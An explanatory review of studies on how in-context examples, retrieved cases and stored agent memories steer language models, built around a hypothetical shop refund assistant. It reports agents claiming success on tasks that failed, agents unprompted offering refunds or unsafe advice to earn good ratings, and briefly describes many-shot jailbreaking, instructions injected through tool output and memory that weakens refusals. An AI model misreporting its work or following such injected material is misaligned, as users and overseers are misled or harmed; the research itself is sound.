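The effect was less consistent when the model had to express a liking or a dislike of being helpful within full responses. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to express a liking 48 percentage points more often than the instruction to express a dislike, but Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express a dislike 51 points more often.

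Training doesn't reinforce the 14-day limit in this way. If training has also made the assistant inclined to please customers, refusing to refund the kettle could be one of the harder instructions to follow, because both the old cases and that inclination would push it towards a refund. The experiment didn't test rules of this kind.

### Reasoning helps, but not always

Camassa and Shiller reran two of the models with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.2's score on full responses rose from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4 70B's rose from 4% to 60%. On fixed phrases, Hermes's score rose from 2% to 68%.

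Reasoning also helped GPT-5.2 a great deal on fixed phrases, raising it to 64% from either 10% or 17%. The paper's main table gives 10% without reasoning, but the table comparing reasoning modes gives 17%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The second table also has GPT-5.2 falling to half after two turns instead of one. The 17% and the two turns both match GPT-5.2's results on sorting questions, so the researchers may have copied the wrong row.

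Hermes's reasoning shows how a model can notice the conflict and still follow the pattern. In one conversation, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but 43 inserted replies were in French. Hermes wavered, decided that the user had probably meant French, and translated into French. As the inference account describes, it used the examples as evidence of what the user wanted. In another conversation, Hermes concluded that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and that it should answer "USA", but then answered "EU".

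Asking a model in advance what it will do is also an unreliable safeguard. On fixed phrases, the models predicted their own behaviour correctly 83.5% of the time, mostly because they expected to follow the pattern and then did. Llama 3.3, however, predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases and did so in 93%. Making a prediction also changed some models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 23 percentage points more often afterwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 27 points less often.

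### Does it matter whose replies they are?

The contrary replies in this experiment appeared as the model's own earlier turns. The shop's prompt would instead present the toaster exchange under a heading that identifies it as a past case. A model might copy its own replies more readily than someone else's, and the heading might give it a reason to discount the case. The averages of 27% and 43% therefore can't be carried over to labelled examples. They are more relevant to systems that insert retrieved examples as earlier turns of the chat.

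Other work confirms that a model's own replies influence it strongly. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that a model writing a new reply attends unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. Whenever the history reached 12 rounds, they deleted everything except the latest round. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1.

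Deleting the history also shortens the prompt, which might help by itself. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) controlled for this by neutralising the content of a model's earlier replies while keeping their length. Results still improved on some tasks and got worse on code, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that final answers stayed close to the model's previous reply whether the conversation up to then had been good or bad. None of these studies compares a model's own replies with somebody else's.

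Camassa and Shiller came closest to testing the label by telling six models that the earlier replies had been forced and that the forcing would stop at some point. Five of the models then answered "USA" more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, so the average gain was only 8 points and not significant (p = 0.56). The researchers attribute Llama's fall to noise in a small sample, but they ran 15 trials at each of several conversation lengths, and a 48-point drop seems too large to be noise. The added text also told the models to be careful to give the requested answer, so the gains may come partly from the extra emphasis.

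Attribution also affected how models responded to moral dilemmas in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), where the prompt attributed a suggestion to the user, the model itself or another AI.

In a larger study, *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) wrote 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as two different file locations for the same output. They kept the wording fixed and changed the order of the instructions, whether they appeared in the same message, and which role they came under. Each message to a chat model has a role, and developers expect the system role, which carries the operator's policy, to take priority over the user role.

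In every Qwen model tested, a policy sent first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, it did 6 to 49 points worse than the same labelled text sent first as a user message. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also did worse with the policy in the system message, although they followed it in most of the conflicts where they took an action. Judging by keywords, fewer than 3% of replies that chose between two instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

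Laddha and colleagues tested instructions, though, and a past case isn't an instruction. To settle the question for the shop, someone would have to give models the same old exchange once as an earlier turn and once as a labelled case, with the rule unchanged.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Camassa and Shiller cite a more worrying risk than the assistant copying one wrong decision. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin and colleagues, 2026) found that a few examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area can lead a model to adopt a broadly misaligned persona and behave badly in areas the examples never covered. In the shop, a handful of old replies in which an employee lied about stock might make the assistant less honest about refunds or safety as well.

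Attackers can also use examples deliberately. As Camassa and Shiller recount, Anil and colleagues (2024) described an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with hundreds of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The chance that the model complies with the next harmful request rises with the number of examples, following a power law. The shop would therefore need to control who can add cases to its store, as well as check whether each case is still correct.

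### Instructions inside retrieved text

A retrieved passage can contain instructions of its own, though it usually doesn't show the model an earlier answer to copy. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how models from 2024 handled such instructions. In some tasks, a model called an external tool to complete the user's request, and the tool returned text containing an instruction. GPT-4o scored 88.6% when the only instructions in that text agreed with the user's request, and 63.8% when the text contained a conflicting instruction.

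Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.0% when everything came in a single user message and 2.2% when the instructions conflicted. The conflict caused only part of this drop, because the model scored just 20.3% when the same material came in separate messages with no conflict.

### Do passages lower adherence without a conflict?

Dong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked whether ordinary retrieved passages make a model worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, FollowRAG, has about 2,800 factual questions, each with one to four constraints on the answer, such as its length, language or keywords. The passages provide facts and are not designed to conflict with the constraints.

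The researchers varied the number of passages from zero up. In small models they had fine-tuned on chats and question-answering data, adherence fell by more than 6% with the first passage. With ten passages, it fell by more than 10% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The passages didn't have to contradict anything, so the models apparently lost track of the constraints. Prompt length alone might explain the drop, because the experiment didn't control for it.

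The fine-tuning may also have contributed. It raised Mistral 7B's score for correct answers from 29.0% to 58.3% but lowered its adherence from 25.8% to 19.3%. A model trained to answer plain questions from passages may learn to ignore anything else in the request.

Training on different data largely solved the problem. Dong and colleagues generated more than 100,000 training items, many of them combining constraints with questions and passages, and used small programs to filter out answers that broke the constraints. Mistral's adherence then reached 47.4%, and adding the first passage lowered the retrained models' scores by less than 3%. All these models are now old and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may be a poor guide to how much a passage distracts a current model.

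### Why 84% becomes 27%

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with more demanding instructions. It has 983 items, built from 491 questions in the logs of Chinese companies, covering areas such as medicine, law and finance. A typical request might be for a table of quarterly revenue by region that marks missing figures "Data Unavailable" and cites both sources where reports disagree. Some items come with irrelevant documents, some with documents that lack the answer, and some with documents that contradict each other.

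On the items with irrelevant documents, the best of 13 models met 83.8% of the constraints but met all of them in only 26.8% of its answers. Miao and colleagues interpret this gap of 57 points as a separate weakness in handling several constraints together. But independent mistakes alone would produce a gap of about this size, by the same multiplication as in Vasileva's test. At 83.8% per constraint, the chance of meeting seven or eight together is already close to the measured figure, and the benchmark's actual average of 8.4 constraints per question gives a slightly lower one:

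$$0.838^{7.5} \approx 0.27 \qquad\qquad 0.838^{8.4} \approx 0.23.$$

The same calculation comes out slightly low for other models too.

| Model | Constraints met | All met, if mistakes are independent | All met, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 83.8% | 23% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 22% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 22% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 15% | 19.5% |
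| Qwen3 8B | 75.5% | 9% | 12.3% |

All five models did slightly better than they would have if their mistakes were independent, probably because mistakes cluster in items that are harder or have more constraints. These results show no sign that combining constraints adds difficulty.

The share of constraints met may overstate how well models follow instructions, because some constraints are conditional. For example, a model may be told to cite both sides if the documents disagree. When they don't disagree, the judge counts the constraint as met. Similarly, the shop's assistant would be credited with following a rule about faulty goods whenever a customer returned something that worked.

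EnterpriseRAG also didn't test its models without retrieved documents. The models might have met just as few of these constraints without them, so the benchmark can't show that retrieval lowers adherence. FollowRAG did test this, but only with much older models and easier instructions.

### Missing and contradictory evidence

The other two groups of items in EnterpriseRAG test whether a model recognises a problem with its documents. When the documents lacked the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 refused to answer 42.7% of the time, the best result of any model, while Qwen3 30B Instruct refused only 6.6% of the time. When the documents contradicted each other, DeepSeek-R1 pointed this out most often, in 44.3% of its answers, while GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5%.

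These scores measure more than how well models follow instructions, because many of the prompts never asked for this behaviour. Of the items with contradictory documents that the researchers compared, 113 included instructions on handling evidence and 193 did not. In those 193, a model that chose the more credible document without mentioning the contradiction would be marked as failing even though it had broken no instruction. The researchers also created more than 90% of the gaps and contradictions themselves. Models recognised natural and artificial contradictions about equally often, but only 27 were natural.

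Explicit instructions seemed to help models recognise contradictions. All 13 models did so significantly more often in items with such instructions. For missing answers, the difference was significant for only two models. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction is visible in the prompt, whereas noticing a gap requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. However, they did not assign the instructions at random, so the items with instructions may have differed in other ways, for example by containing more obvious contradictions. Removing the instruction from some items and adding it to others would give a fairer test.

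Models can refuse much more reliably in a simpler setting. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the supplied text and gave it three true passages on unrelated topics. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it had known most of the answers when it received no passages. EnterpriseRAG's documents are on the right topic but lack the necessary detail, so a model can more easily mistake them for an answer. Its models also had to keep track of about eight constraints.

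Such strict obedience can reduce accuracy. With passages from a normal search, the same model was about six percentage points less accurate than with no passages. For instance, without passages it could name the football team Colin Kaepernick played for, but when the search missed the relevant passage, it replied that it didn't have enough information. The comparison isn't exact, because the version without passages needed a different instruction. When the researchers put false information into the passages, the model wasn't allowed to rely on anything else.

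An instruction that the 14-day limit overrides any past case would help the shop more than one to answer only from the retrieved material. The EnterpriseRAG results give some reason to think this could work, since the conflict between the limit and the case would be visible in the prompt. But EnterpriseRAG scored models on whether they reported a contradiction, and the shop's assistant also has to apply the limit.

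## Do errors in stored cases spread to new outputs?

Suppose the assistant copies the toaster case and accepts the kettle on day 20. If the shop saves that exchange, the assistant may use it to answer the next customer with a late return. Many agents learn by storing their past runs and retrieving them later. Experiments show that stored wrong answers lead to more wrong answers, and that checking answers before storing them can prevent much of the damage. It is less clear whether agents should store the runs or general lessons drawn from them.

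### How one wrong reply leads to others

Like the shop's assistant, such an agent adds the stored cases most similar to each request to its prompt before answering. If its storage policy allows, it then stores the request and its answer. It may also have a deletion policy that removes some cases.

The toaster case was correct when the shop stored it, but the kettle acceptance was wrong from the start. The kettle case has a recent date, so a filter that removed old cases would keep it. The system would probably retrieve it as the closest match for a customer who wants to return a kettle on day 18.

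A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose the assistant retrieves one case per request. It answers wrongly 5% of the time when that case is correct and 90% of the time when it is wrong. If *x* is the share of wrong cases in the store, the share of wrong answers is

$$p = 0.05\,(1-x) + 0.90\,x.$$

If the shop stores every answer, the store eventually has the same share of errors as the answers, so *x* = *p*. That happens at one in three, although the assistant makes only 5% errors when its examples are correct. Now suppose a judge lets every correct answer into the store but only a fraction *a* of the wrong ones. The share of errors among newly stored cases is then

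$$x = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-p)}.$$

The table gives the long-run share of wrong answers for different judges. It includes a version in which the assistant follows a wrong case only 60% of the time.

| Wrong answers the judge keeps out | Wrong case followed 60% of the time | Wrong case followed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Half | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| 80% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% |

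Even a mediocre judge helps a great deal, especially if the model copies closely. But the calculation assumes that the search is equally likely to retrieve any case. In a real search, wrong acceptances would mostly come up for other customers with late returns, who would then get wrong answers far more often than the calculated average.

### Four policies for storing cases

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this loop on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and retrieves four past cases per task. Another plans a car's path over the next three seconds and retrieves one case. The third identifies the type of attack in network traffic and retrieves three. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored cases each.

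The researchers compared four storage policies. One never added runs to the store, and another added every run. Under automatic selection, a language model decided whether a run was good enough to keep. The strictest policy kept a run only if its output matched the true answer or, in the driving task, came close enough to the true path. The paper calls this human evaluation, but the researchers simulated the human with the benchmark's answers.

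| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Automatic selection | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Selection against the true answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The health-records and driving agents did worse with adding everything than with adding nothing, even though their stores were more than ten times as large. On network attacks, the first three policies differ by at most eight of the 1,200 test tasks, so those differences mean little.

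Automatic selection gave mixed results. On driving, it did worse than the fixed store. On health records, the agent was more than twice as accurate with it as when every run was added, even though the judge, which was the model's own signal that it had finished the task, was poor. The store gained about 1,780 runs, but the agent got only about 750 of the 2,392 tasks right, so more than half of the added runs must have been wrong. Perhaps keeping out unfinished runs was enough to help, since even a program that gives the wrong answer can show how to query the database.

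The strictest policy did best for all three agents, but it needs the correct answer to every task, which an agent in use rarely has. The shop is better placed than most because a program could check each reply to an ordinary return against the 14-day limit before storing it, but it has no such program for judging whether a refusal was courteous.

### How closely do agents follow their memories?

When an agent's input is similar to that of a retrieved case, its output tends to be similar too. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. For the health-records agent, they compared questions using embedding similarity and programs using a tool that detects copied code. As the store grew, the agents found closer matches and their outputs became more similar to the retrieved ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on driving.

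This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar problems often have similar correct answers. For example, two cars approaching the same junction at the same speed should probably take the same path, even if neither uses stored cases.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same cases as before but replaced the stored paths with the true ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the stored paths had been harming its plans. Under the add-everything and automatic-selection policies, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. This is error propagation, in which an agent repeats a mistake from a retrieved case and stores the result, which it can then retrieve in later tasks.

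When the agent's results were selected by comparing them with the true answer, the gap closed instead. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the true ones. Small errors in a case therefore need not accumulate if the agent discards its worst results. But when the researchers added large random errors to the initial store, performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added no new cases to it.

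### Which cases should an agent delete?

A case can also be a bad example without containing an error. Xiong and colleagues found cases that resembled new tasks but whose outputs differed from the agent's outputs on those tasks. They call this misaligned experience replay, and suggest that such cases give the agent little guidance and make it rely on its own reasoning. The noisy kettle would be such a case if the assistant retrieved it for the customer on day 20 and rightly refused the return.

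They tested three deletion policies. One periodically removes cases that the agent has rarely or never retrieved since the last check. For health records, for instance, it deleted any case that the agent had not used in the past 200 tasks. Another looks at results. If $\Phi_m$ is the judge's score for the *m*-th task that used a case, and the agent has used it *f* times, the policy deletes the case once *f* is large enough and

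$$\frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f}\Phi_m \le \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold. The agent must have used a case about five times before this policy can remove it, so one bad result is not enough.

The last policy combines the two. The paper's formula multiplies the two conditions, which would delete a case only if it met both. But the combined policy left smaller stores than either policy alone, so the experiments evidently deleted any case that met either condition.

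| Judge | Deletion policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| True answer | Rarely used | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| True answer | Poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| True answer | Combined | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Automatic | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Automatic | Rarely used | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Automatic | Poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
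| Automatic | Combined | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting rarely used cases removed more than half of each store and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in every test. With judgments based on the true answer, the combined policy reduced the health-records store from 1,012 cases to 248 and raised accuracy by four points.

How well it works to delete cases with poor results depends on how accurately the judge rates them. On network attacks, deletion raised accuracy by more than four points when the judge had the true answer, but lowered it by more than seven when the judge was a language model, probably because the language model removed useful cases. The shop would also lose useful cases if it judged them by customer satisfaction. The customer with the raincoat was presumably unhappy to be refused, so the shop would delete the one case that shows the assistant how to apply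 the limit to a late return.

### When good ratings reward the wrong behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what agents do when their memories contain ratings of this kind. In one of their illustrations, a customer service agent whose memory shows that refunds tend to earn positive feedback starts offering refunds that nobody asked for. Every record in its memory may be accurate, but the agent makes an error by treating the rating as the goal.

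The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. They put each history in the prompts of seven models, and a language model and a person judged whether the responses were safe. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good feedback before but now harmed the user or another interested party. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses and Gemini the highest. In a medical case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

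Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to make this mistake tempting, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They report similar results when simulated conversations produced the history. The test measured harm to people's interests rather than breaches of a written policy, so it doesn't show whether a stated 14-day limit would have prevented the mistake. A store that kept only well-rated replies would at least make the limit harder to follow, because most of those replies would be acceptances.

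Memory also weakened a coding agent's refusals. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems, and the strategies it distilled from them were in its prompt when it received harmful coding requests. Its refusal rate was 54.4%, compared with 99.4% for an agent without memory, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 0.6%. Some of the effect may come from having a longer prompt full of coding advice. Still, general lessons can evidently affect how well an agent follows rules that the lessons don't mention.

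### The case for storing lessons

The main argument for storing lessons instead of runs is that a lesson, such as "count the days since purchase and compare them with the limit", contains no old decision for the model to copy. A few examples support this.

In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a coding agent received a memory from a different task, predicting house prices. When the memory was the full run, the agent copied its commands, which caused errors because they were specific to the old task. The agent succeeded when it instead received a short insight that included advice to inspect the evaluation requirements and adapt to library changes. The paper reports more generally that abstract memories transferred better between tasks.

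*STRATA* (2026) describes a worse failure in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The agent had to find a living thing, but its memory returned a step-by-step procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. This closely resembles the shop's problem, where nearly identical requests can end with the return being accepted or refused.

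The remedy in *STRATA* keeps the detailed procedures but links those with opposite goals, so retrieving one also retrieves a warning and the correct procedure. The ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 89.8 with links placed by hand, and to 96.7 with links placed by a rule. The shop could similarly link each acceptance to a refusal that differs only in the number of days. The model still has to follow the warning in its prompt.

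The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also cites evidence that raw records of earlier runs can harm performance on new tasks where abstract insights do not. But it reports that dedicated memory methods help only in some settings, and that just keeping earlier material in the prompt can match or beat them.

Lessons may be safer partly because models follow them less. *STRATA* calls abstract memories safer but weaker than concrete procedures. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hippo* that Zhao and colleagues replaced condensed lessons with meaningless symbols and found that task success did not consistently fall. Wrong lessons may therefore do little damage if agents gain little from lessons in general.

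### How errors get into lessons

To write a lesson, a model has to decide which details of a run mattered. It might conclude from the two kettles returned on days 9 and 12 that the shop accepts kettle returns. The assistant could then accept a kettle on day 20 and store that run. If someone deleted the lesson, the model might find three accepted kettles in the stored runs and write the same lesson again.

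Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared stored runs with stored lessons in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three models went through ten rounds. In each round, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then took a separate test with the memory frozen. The table shows final scores averaged over the three environments.

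| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Stored runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Stored runs, temporary lessons | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Stored lessons still outperformed no memory, but stored runs outperformed lessons in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment. These runs included outcome labels, so the agent could see which attempts had failed. The health-records agent that stored everything had no such labels, which may be one reason its memory did so much harm.

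The last row is the researchers' own method, Anti-Persistence. It writes new lessons for each task and then throws them away:

1. The agent looks up to ten similar past attempts and how well different uses of memory worked in them.
2. It chooses to read stored runs directly, extract useful actions from successful runs, write a strategy from them, or write warnings based on failures.
3. It retrieves the relevant runs, writes the guidance if needed, and attempts the task.
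4. During training, it stores the run and its outcome. It always discards the guidance.

The choice in the second step balances past results against the need to try each option. If an option has an average reward $\hat{r}$ and appears in *n* of the *N* attempts, its score is

$$\hat{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

In the paper's worked example, the task is to heat an egg, *N* is 10 and *c* is 0.5. Warnings have an average reward of 0.65 from two attempts, so they score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. Reading the runs directly has an average reward of 0.10, also from two attempts, so it scores 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64. The agent therefore writes warnings, such as not to heat an object before picking it up.

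Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks. Discarding it gave better results in all four tests. The difference was largest in ALFWorld for Llama-4-Scout, which succeeded on 54.7% of tasks when discarding guidance and 26.7% when storing it. For Qwen in the same environment, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

These results favour temporary lessons, but they don't show that errors passed from one lesson to the next. To check for this, the researchers flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. Lessons written from runs that had used a flagged lesson were flagged more often in most of the six settings, by as much as 55 percentage points. The researchers state that this is only an association. Hard tasks alone could produce it if they tend to retrieve certain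 lessons and also tend to fail.

A more direct test of wrong lessons found little harm. For each of 30 tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote one correct lesson and one with a wrong rule. Qwen succeeded on 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with the correct lessons and 20% with the wrong ones. The drop with wrong lessons is about one task, so in this small test the correct lessons helped much more than the wrong ones hurt. The test measured only immediate effects, so it couldn't detect errors that build up over many rounds.

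Checking lessons before storing them helped, as it does for runs. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, the lesson-based agent's success rate in WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Apparently, a lesson can pass a check and still be unhelpful for many of the tasks it is retrieved for.

### What happens when lessons keep changing?

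Errors can also enter when a model revises its stored lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that as agents kept condensing new runs into their memory, their performance improved briefly or levelled off, then declined. Some ended up performing worse than the same agent with no memory. The models sometimes grouped runs that had little in common, and the same runs could produce quite different lessons depending on how the updates were ordered and grouped. In WebShop, agents that kept the raw runs did not show this decline.

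Song and colleagues saw a similar decline with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on a long series of coding tasks. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which both store condensed experience, helped at first, but the model eventually did worse with them than with no memory. Their own system, Hippo, also stores lessons but did not decline. After 400 tasks, the model with Hippo solved 86% of a set of earlier tasks and 82% of a set of new ones. With the other two systems, it solved at most 62% of the earlier tasks and 60% of the new ones. By then Hippo held 83 lessons and ReasoningBank held 665.

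Hippo makes eight attempts at each task. A judge marks attempts that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons, and the model writes a short reflection on each. It then compares all eight attempts to produce one lesson that states when it applies. Before storing the lesson, it checks related ones, removes duplicates and replaces any that conflict. The researchers used WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, to test which parts of this process matter.

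| Memory with GPT-5.6 Sol | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| A separate summary of each attempt, all kept | 61.3% |
| One lesson from comparing attempts, all kept | 70.1% |
| One lesson from comparing attempts, free rewriting | 54.6% |
| One lesson from comparing attempts, adding and deleting | 72.9% |

With free rewriting, the model could edit and merge any retrieved lesson, and the agent scored almost ten points lower than with no memory. Hippo's normal policy lets the model replace a lesson but leaves the wording of all others unchanged. Lessons thus seem to do the most damage when a model keeps rewording them, perhaps because each revision can drop a condition from the original lesson.

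On WebArena, Hippo's judge had access to the official result and the correct answer, the same advantage that the best policy had in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues. In the tests on software bugs, its judge had neither, and Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%. A strong model that compares several attempts may therefore judge some tasks well enough. However, the agent must attempt each task eight times while it learns.

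### One lesson and three failed tasks

An earlier version of Hippo shows how a correct answer can lead to a bad lesson. The agent had to find the code repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer and advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold.

The agent later retrieved this lesson for three related tasks. In each task, some repositories did pass the threshold, but the agent still answered "N/A" and failed in all eight attempts. The lesson was true, but it gave the agent an easy answer without explaining how to check whether that answer applied.

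In a later version, the lesson was that the agent should open its list of projects, sort them by stars and verify the numbers. The agent then succeeded at the same three tasks, and a fourth, in all eight attempts. Song and colleagues caution that they had made two changes at once, either of which could account for the better lesson. The new version excluded lucky successes from the comparison, and it no longer showed the correct answer to the model that wrote the lesson.

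Lucky successes are a problem for any policy that stores a run because its answer was right. The official checker accepted 7,937 WebArena attempts, and Hippo's judge flagged 412 of them as lucky. The agent had given no answer in 345 of those 412. People who reviewed a sample of accepted attempts mostly agreed with the judge. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered success rates by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the website.

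The kettle refusal that cites an invented ten-day limit would also be a lucky success. If the shop stored it because the decision was right, the assistant could copy the false limit into later replies.

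## What happens when the rules change after a case was stored?

The toaster case became outdated only when the shop shortened its return limit, so checking it before storing it would not have kept it out. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with software tools that change without warning. Agents that had used a tool successfully kept using it in the old way after it changed, and often did worse than agents that had never used it.

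### From "attendees" to "guests"

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions, A and B, that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for an event's participants was called "attendees" in version A and "guests" in version B. In another pair, priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

Agents with valid experience completed an earlier task and then a final task of the same kind, both on the same version. Agents with outdated experience also completed both tasks, but did the earlier one on the other version. Agents with no experience did only the final task. The researchers tested six models and ran each change in both directions. They repeated any earlier task that failed, so the experience always came from a successful attempt.

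In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went through these steps:

1. On version A, it scheduled an event and put Frank and Paul in "attendees". The calendar stored both names.
2. The calendar switched to version B. Nobody told the agent, but the tool definition in its prompt, which lists the fields the tool accepts, now said "guests".
3. The user asked for a security review with Grace and Erin.
4. The agent wrote "attendees" again.
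5. The calendar ignored the unknown field, stored an event with no participants, and replied that it had accepted the request.
6. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

### Worse than no experience

The table shows how often agents completed the final task, depending on where they could learn about the change.

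| Type of change | Where the agent could find it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value | Tool definition and documentation | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Field or value | Documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Meaning of a number | Documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number | Nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the first three rows, the documentation was complete and a single search would have returned it. Agents with outdated experience still failed 348 times in these conditions, and they reported success in 347 of those runs.

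In the last row, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might state that priority is a number from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. Experience was valuable because the user had explained the numbering in the earlier request. After the change, that explanation was false, but every agent still followed it on its first attempt.

The drop from 63% to 23% is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers ran each change in both directions, so an agent that always made the same guess would be right half the time, while one that trusted the old explanation would be wrong every time until it checked the result. Trusting the explanation was also reasonable, because nothing in the documentation contradicted it. The 49% in the first row is harder to excuse, because the correct field or value was in the prompt.

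The two versions of the mail client also differed in their default recipients for replies. Agents with outdated experience always specified the recipients, so this change never affected the result.

### Why didn't the agents notice?

Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched the documentation before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs. Agents without experience searched in every run when only the documentation listed the fields. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that a field had disappeared from the tool definition but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

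The models differed mainly in what they did after the first attempt. Every service had a tool for reading back what it had stored. The next table covers outdated experience with complete documentation and tool definitions.

| Model | First attempt used the old form | Read back the result | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80% | 53% | 70% |
| Inkling | 64% | 0% | 38% |
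| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61% | 0% | 35% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 92% | 23% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Qwen copied the old call about as often as most of the other models, but it always read back the result and corrected the mistake. Among runs that started with the old form, across all six models, 94 of the 97 that read back the result succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that didn't. Reading back the result serves as the revise step in case-based reasoning.

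Success fell as outdated experience accumulated, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, it stayed at 97% or higher. This fits the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues described.

Xu and colleagues also varied how the agents stored their experience. In these tests, the final request, such as one for a meeting with "my review panel", depended on the earlier request, so agents without memory almost always failed.

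| Form of the experience | Valid | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file written by the agent | 99% | 72% |
| Three retrieved notes from that file | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Agents with retrieved notes lost the least, perhaps because they searched the documentation more often than agents with the full conversation. The shop's assistant also retrieves its cases, but each case contains a complete old reply, so the cases are more like the full conversation than like notes.

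### Warnings, instructions and checks

The researchers then tried to help agents whose conversations included outdated experience. A model call in the table is one request to the language model, so more calls make a task slower and more expensive.

| Documentation | Added to help the agent | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| Complete | Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
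| Complete | Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 |
| Complete | Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 |
| Complete | Documentation itself beside the request | 99% | 2.9 |
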